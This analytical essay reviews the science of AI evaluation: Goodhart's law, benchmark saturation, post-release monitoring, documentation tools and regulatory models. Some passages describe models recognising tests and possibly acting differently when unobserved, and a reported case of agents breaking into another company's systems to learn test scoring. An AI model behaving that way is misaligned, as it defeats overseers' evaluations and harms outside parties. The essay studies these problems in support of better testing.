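All these methods assume that the AI system stays the same while researchers improve their instruments. The main objection to the paper's comparison is that a benchmark gives developers a reason to change their models, whereas a thermometer has no such effect on the weather. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) bases its argument on the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that people who know how they will be assessed start to pursue the measure instead of its purpose.

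*Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) recounts an example from the car industry, which the 2025 paper holds up as a model. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and reduced the cars' emissions only while a test was running. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at 40 times the US limit.

Yarin Gal, an Oxford computer scientist who had advised the UK government's AI testing teams, concludes that evaluators should "always assume your evaluation setting is adversarial." He had seen milder versions of the problem when running a competition for programs that mark tumours on brain scans. If the organisers penalised only false alarms, a program could get a perfect score by never reporting a tumour. They closed that loophole and others, but entrants still found ways to raise their scores without making their programs safer, so the organisers revised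 the scoring for the following year. Gal also recommends keeping a private set of questions, and having one group of people design a safety measure and another try to break it.

Gasser and his co-authors think AI makes the trap worse because models learn from an evaluation while it is going on. This goes too far for ordinary benchmarks, since answering questions does not alter a model. Models usually adapt because developers train the next version with the test in mind or let test questions slip into the training data, as OpenAI disclosed it had done by accident with GPT-4. But Gasser and his co-authors also cite direct evidence that leading models can recognise when someone is testing them. METR, an independent evaluation group, reported in August 2026 that AI agents in a security test had broken into another company's systems, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

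Even without cheating, tests can become too easy for newer models. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best model scored about 5 per cent when the tier was launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later reached 13 per cent, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* records, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised set (rounded up to 98 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*), and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

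OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, so there was reason to suspect cheating. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of those it could not. With so few problems the difference could be chance, but cheating would have produced the opposite result. The rise in scores appears to reflect real progress in mathematics. Tier 4 may measure ability well up to its limit, but it cannot compare systems that have passed that limit. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch also runs a collection of problems that no mathematician has solved, with specialists and custom-built programs to check the answers, so both the kind of problem and the method of marking are different.

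### Remedies, and the black box

Gasser and his co-authors expect every measure to decay, and want the institutions that oversee AI to plan for it. They say reviewers should regularly ask who is being harmed and whether a measure still tracks what it was meant to. Regulators should use several measures that constrain one another instead of a single combined score, and should find out why a benchmark failed before replacing it. Each major evaluation framework should have a sunset clause, so that its benchmarks lapse unless someone revalidates them.

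Most of this extends the second demand more than it contradicts it. The expiry date is the most useful addition, because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep using an old test. Using several measures protects less than it seems to if they share a weakness. Given what Desai and colleagues found about scoring formats, five safety tests marked by the same language model might be little better than one.

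Models that detect tests also complicate the 2025 paper's preference for treating AI systems as black boxes. Two systems could behave identically in every test, even if one behaves differently when it detects no test. Better questions will not reveal the difference if that system still detects the test. Gasser and his co-authors want developers to build systems whose internal states and decisions outsiders can examine. That is harder than inspecting a car's software, because nobody wrote a language model's behaviour line by line.

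Weidinger and colleagues have a partial reply. They call the black-box approach helpful, which does not rule out looking inside the system, and they want testers to compare test results from before release with what happens afterwards. Measurements on the road exposed Volkswagen in this way. Such monitoring could catch a model whose behaviour drifts from its test results, if the failures are common and visible, such as code that users keep misreading. But Gasser and his co-authors cite a US government report of March 2026 that found this monitoring still underdeveloped. It is also of little use against a severe failure that happens only once. To guard against such a failure, testers would want evidence from inside the system before release, and Weidinger and colleagues do not discuss how to get it.

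## Who should run the tests, and what has been built since?

Someone has to pay for trials with real users, watch systems after release and get information from companies that may not want to give it. Weidinger and colleagues' third demand is therefore for institutions that can do this work, and for shared tools and norms to support them. They use the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) as models.

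### Two agencies and their history

Weidinger and her co-authors credit the chemist Harvey Wiley, the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams and others with the campaign that led to the 1938 US drug law, which they say created the FDA. In their account, Wiley's team at the FDA spent years studying the effects of suspect chemicals on volunteers known as the "Poison Squad". They argue that the team would have lacked the resources and coordination for such long experiments without a single agency in charge of testing.

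The dates are wrong. Wiley began feeding borax and other preservatives to his volunteers in 1902, as head of the Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Chemistry. He and Adams campaigned for an earlier law, the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. Wiley left the government in 1912 and died in 1930, the year the FDA took its present name. Congress passed the 1938 law after the medicine Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about a hundred people. Its maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous liquid without testing the mixture for safety, which no law required.

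The lesson holds in part, because Wiley's experiments do show what a government office with a budget and a laboratory can find out over several years. But his bureau could not keep a product off the market, and even the 1906 act mainly let officials pursue adulterated or mislabelled goods already on sale. The FDA gained the power to refuse a new drug only in 1938, more than thirty years after Wiley's public tests, when companies were first required to give it evidence that a drug was safe before selling it.

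The paper's road safety example is the 1966 law that Ralph Nader and other campaigners won, which set up NHTSA's predecessor. Weidinger and colleagues add a figure of 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012, from a 2015 NHTSA report. They cite "Britannica" for this figure, but the only Britannica entry in their bibliography is a biography of Samuel Hopkins Adams.

NHTSA's report, *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, estimates how many more people would have died without seat belts, airbags and other safety technology. Regulation cannot account for all of the lives saved, because the count begins six years before the law and includes equipment that manufacturers fitted before any standard required it, as well as some that no standard required. Federal rules surely put much of this equipment into cars sooner, but the total does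 not separate the effect of the rules from that of the technology.

Nader's own explanation, which Weidinger and colleagues also cite, supports them better. He attributed much of the success to enforcement. NHTSA regularly measured things like braking and handling, and by the early 1980s this had led to recalls of millions of defective vehicles and tyres. Nader was defending a law he had fought for, but the recalls show that test results had consequences for manufacturers, whereas many of the AI audits that Birhane and colleagues collected had none.

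### Tools, templates and money

Much of what Weidinger and colleagues want is more modest than a new regulator. Researchers can already run the same tests on many models using shared software, such as Inspect, a free platform from the British government's AI testing institute, and the evaluation harness from the research group EleutherAI.

Documentation templates can also spread good testing practices. A model card is a short description that developers publish with a model. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Deborah Raji and others proposed a template that includes test results broken down by demographic group, so a team with only an average score must do more testing to complete it. Weidinger and her co-authors, who include Mitchell and Raji, write that the template made such breakdowns more common throughout machine learning.

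Their example of the cost is HELM, a large set of language-model tests from Stanford. Running it once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for commercial models and took 20,000 hours on A100 chips for the open ones. A single chip would have needed more than two years. Older tests such as GLUE ran on a laptop within a few hours.

The example shows that benchmarks have become expensive, but HELM is still mostly the kind of testing the paper finds insufficient. Studies with people don't necessarily have higher direct costs. Bean and colleagues paid the participants in their medical trial about a tenth of HELM's fees, although that excludes the researchers' time. Following users for months or investigating incidents across an industry would require permanent staff, and the paper doesn't estimate the cost of either.

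Weidinger and colleagues also do not name a body that should be responsible, set a timetable or propose a pass mark. They suggest starting with the riskiest uses, such as medicine, law, education and finance, or with systems that affect the most vulnerable people, in the hope that better testing there will help everyone. That order is sensible, but a city that followed all their advice could learn that its housing chatbot misleads one resident in ten and still have no rule for deciding whether to use it.

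### What governments have built

The United States and Britain both have public bodies that test advanced AI. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) describes how their names and missions have changed. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Evaluations remain central to its work. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and its first core goal is to develop and run evaluations of advanced systems. Such institutes advise governments and work with companies but have no regulatory powers, so they resemble Wiley's bureau more than the modern FDA.

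In 2026 other parts of the US government came closer to deciding which models could be released. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, though it disclaimed any licensing requirement. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. Officials had gained something like the FDA's power to hold back a product. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders could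 not see what a company had to prove.

CAISI has also studied how AI systems are monitored after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with some 200 people from companies, universities, civil society and federal agencies. Participants agreed that somebody should monitor AI systems in use, but the field had few settled methods or even shared terms. One participant did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Incident databases each apply their own criteria, and some participants thought incident collection depended too much on news coverage. AI companies have little incentive to report their own failures, whereas drug companies are legally required to report suspected side effects to a regulator.

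Several meeting participants asked who should do the monitoring, and one asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Rao and her co-authors list these as open questions, so a year after the 2025 paper left the matter out, a government testing body had still not settled it. Their evidence consists of concerns recorded in meeting notes and does not measure how much monitoring companies do. Continuity may also be a problem, because by the time NIST published the report, four of its eight authors had left the agency.

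Rao and colleagues quote Weidinger and her co-authors on the value of comparing pre-release tests with post-release results. The quotation shows that people inside government read the 2025 paper. But it is a small part of a long review that started from other papers on monitoring, so it doesn't show that the 2025 paper prompted the review.

### Opening the results to inspection

Published scores often come with too little information to check them, and researchers outside government have worked on this more basic problem. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 paper and shares an author with it, Sanmi Koyejo. It introduces an online tool that gathers scores from leaderboards, testing software and other sources, and shows what information is missing from each score. If someone reports that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH, for example, the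 tool traces the figure to a particular subset of problems and a scoring rule.

The tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and roughly 102,000 results. At least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. The most common omissions were maximum answer length and temperature. The typical benchmark had about three of the 28 documentation items the researchers looked for. Model cards may have encouraged better testing, but templates haven't been enough to get the results properly documented.

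Independent checks were also rare. Results came from only one party for 98.2 per cent of the pairings of a model with a benchmark. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same measure, and the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent threshold in 94 of them. Some of those differences may be due to chance, since the threshold does not account for variation between runs. On the 180 pairings that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders supplied 16.6 per cent of the basic settings on average and developers supplied none. The tool collects much of its material automatically, though, so it may count a setting as missing when a developer has published it elsewhere.

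Reuel and colleagues give no grades or pass marks because they want readers to see the omissions and judge for themselves. This may put some pressure on developers, but it doesn't oblige them to fill the gaps.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that evaluators publish every question, the exact test conditions, and each model's answer and score, wherever law and ethics allow. Like the 2025 paper, it calls for a science of evaluation with shared infrastructure, though it does not cite that paper. The researchers behind it built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models.

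With such data, evaluators can test the questions themselves. A question's difficulty is the average share of the available marks that models earn on it, so a higher figure means an easier question. Its discrimination is the correlation, across models, between the score on that question and the total score on all the others. Good questions have a clearly positive correlation, because models that do well overall tend to get them right. A value near zero or below suggests that the answer key is wrong, the wording is ambiguous or the question tests something different from the others. The researchers found such questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge.

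They also examined simple deduction puzzles from a benchmark called bAbI. A typical puzzle states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped puzzles on which models succeeded and failed in similar ways, the groups matched the puzzles' answers. One group contained only puzzles whose answer was "sheep", and in another the answer was almost always "wolf". Models' scores therefore depended partly on which animals they tended to name, as well as on any ability to deduce, and an overall score would not have shown this.

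Publishing every question makes it easier for developers to train on the test, deliberately or not. The proposal is to withhold some questions, delay the release of others or restrict access to registered researchers. Those safeguards fit Gal's advice to keep a private set, but according to the proposal's appendix, nobody has yet established how well they work in practice. The objection about extra work is weaker, because evaluators already have the answers once they have run a test and mainly need to convert, check and upload them.

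### Who decides what counts as safe?

Abdu and Jacobs cite the 2025 paper for the weakness of current benchmarks, but their main concern is who chooses the tests, a political question that more data would not settle. They use "technical standard" to mean an agreed procedure that experts develop and a recognised body usually approves. In other industries, testers check whether a product meets an existing standard. Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI companies often produce the test first and then treat the score as if it had the authority of a standard. A company that designs its own tests for child safety or election misinformation can come to look like an expert on children or elections. It can also choose the tests that suit it, because there are many tests and little agreement about them.

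As one example, Abdu and Jacobs cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" and much less developed than for aeroplanes and cars, a comparison Weidinger and colleagues also use. Amodei asked for public funding of measurement. Abdu and Jacobs interpret this as a reason to delay regulation while technical experts, many of them in the industry, do more research.

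Weidinger and her co-authors do not ask for delay, and their examples of drug laws and vehicle recalls suggest that they favour enforcement. But a company could cite their account of an immature field as a reason to wait, since they name no regulator and no deadline. The history of drug regulation is a good argument against waiting. Congress passed the 1938 drug law before drug testing was a mature science, and the randomised trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, which became a model for later drug trials, came about ten years afterwards.

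Abdu and Jacobs rely on public statements and policy documents, which show how companies and officials talk about evaluations but not how often regulators defer to them. They also acknowledge that industry has sometimes captured ordinary standards bodies, so making evaluations more like standards would not be enough. They want agreed standards to come before evaluations, and they want the people AI systems affect to have a say. Their criticism comes from within the field, since Jacobs co-authored Wallach and colleagues' position paper on measurement.

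*The Benchmark Trap* draws on the philosopher Iris Marion Young to argue that benchmarks can produce injustice even when most researchers mean well. The best scores bring prestige and investment, and competing for them takes computing power that small laboratories cannot afford. Most popular language-model benchmarks test only English, so work on less widely used languages earns less recognition. Much research on toxic language also relies on one scoring tool, the Perspective API, and therefore on its definition of toxicity.

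The essay supports more rigorous testing but warns those building an evaluation science against an "inside-only" view. It mentions work by Koyejo and the EvalEval Coalition, which created Evaluation Cards. Even a well-documented score can measure only what a few wealthy institutions thought important. The warning matters for the third demand because more expensive tests could widen the gap between rich and poor laboratories unless public bodies or other funders share the cost.

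Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that "evaluations are not neutral", since testing some things means neglecting others. They would give priority to high-risk uses and vulnerable groups, but they do not explain who should decide what to test first, or how tenants, patients or students could challenge that decision.

Five of the paper's ten authors worked at AI companies, and Koyejo, at Stanford, has disclosed research support from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, among other funders. Those ties are a reason to look closely at who would control the new institutions, though they do not make the argument wrong, and the paper criticises the way companies use benchmark scores. Even HELM's testers had a lower bill because Anthropic and Microsoft let them use their models for free. Testers who depend on free access have a reason to avoid offending the companies, so the "uncompromised" platforms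 that Weidinger and colleagues want would need to get access another way.
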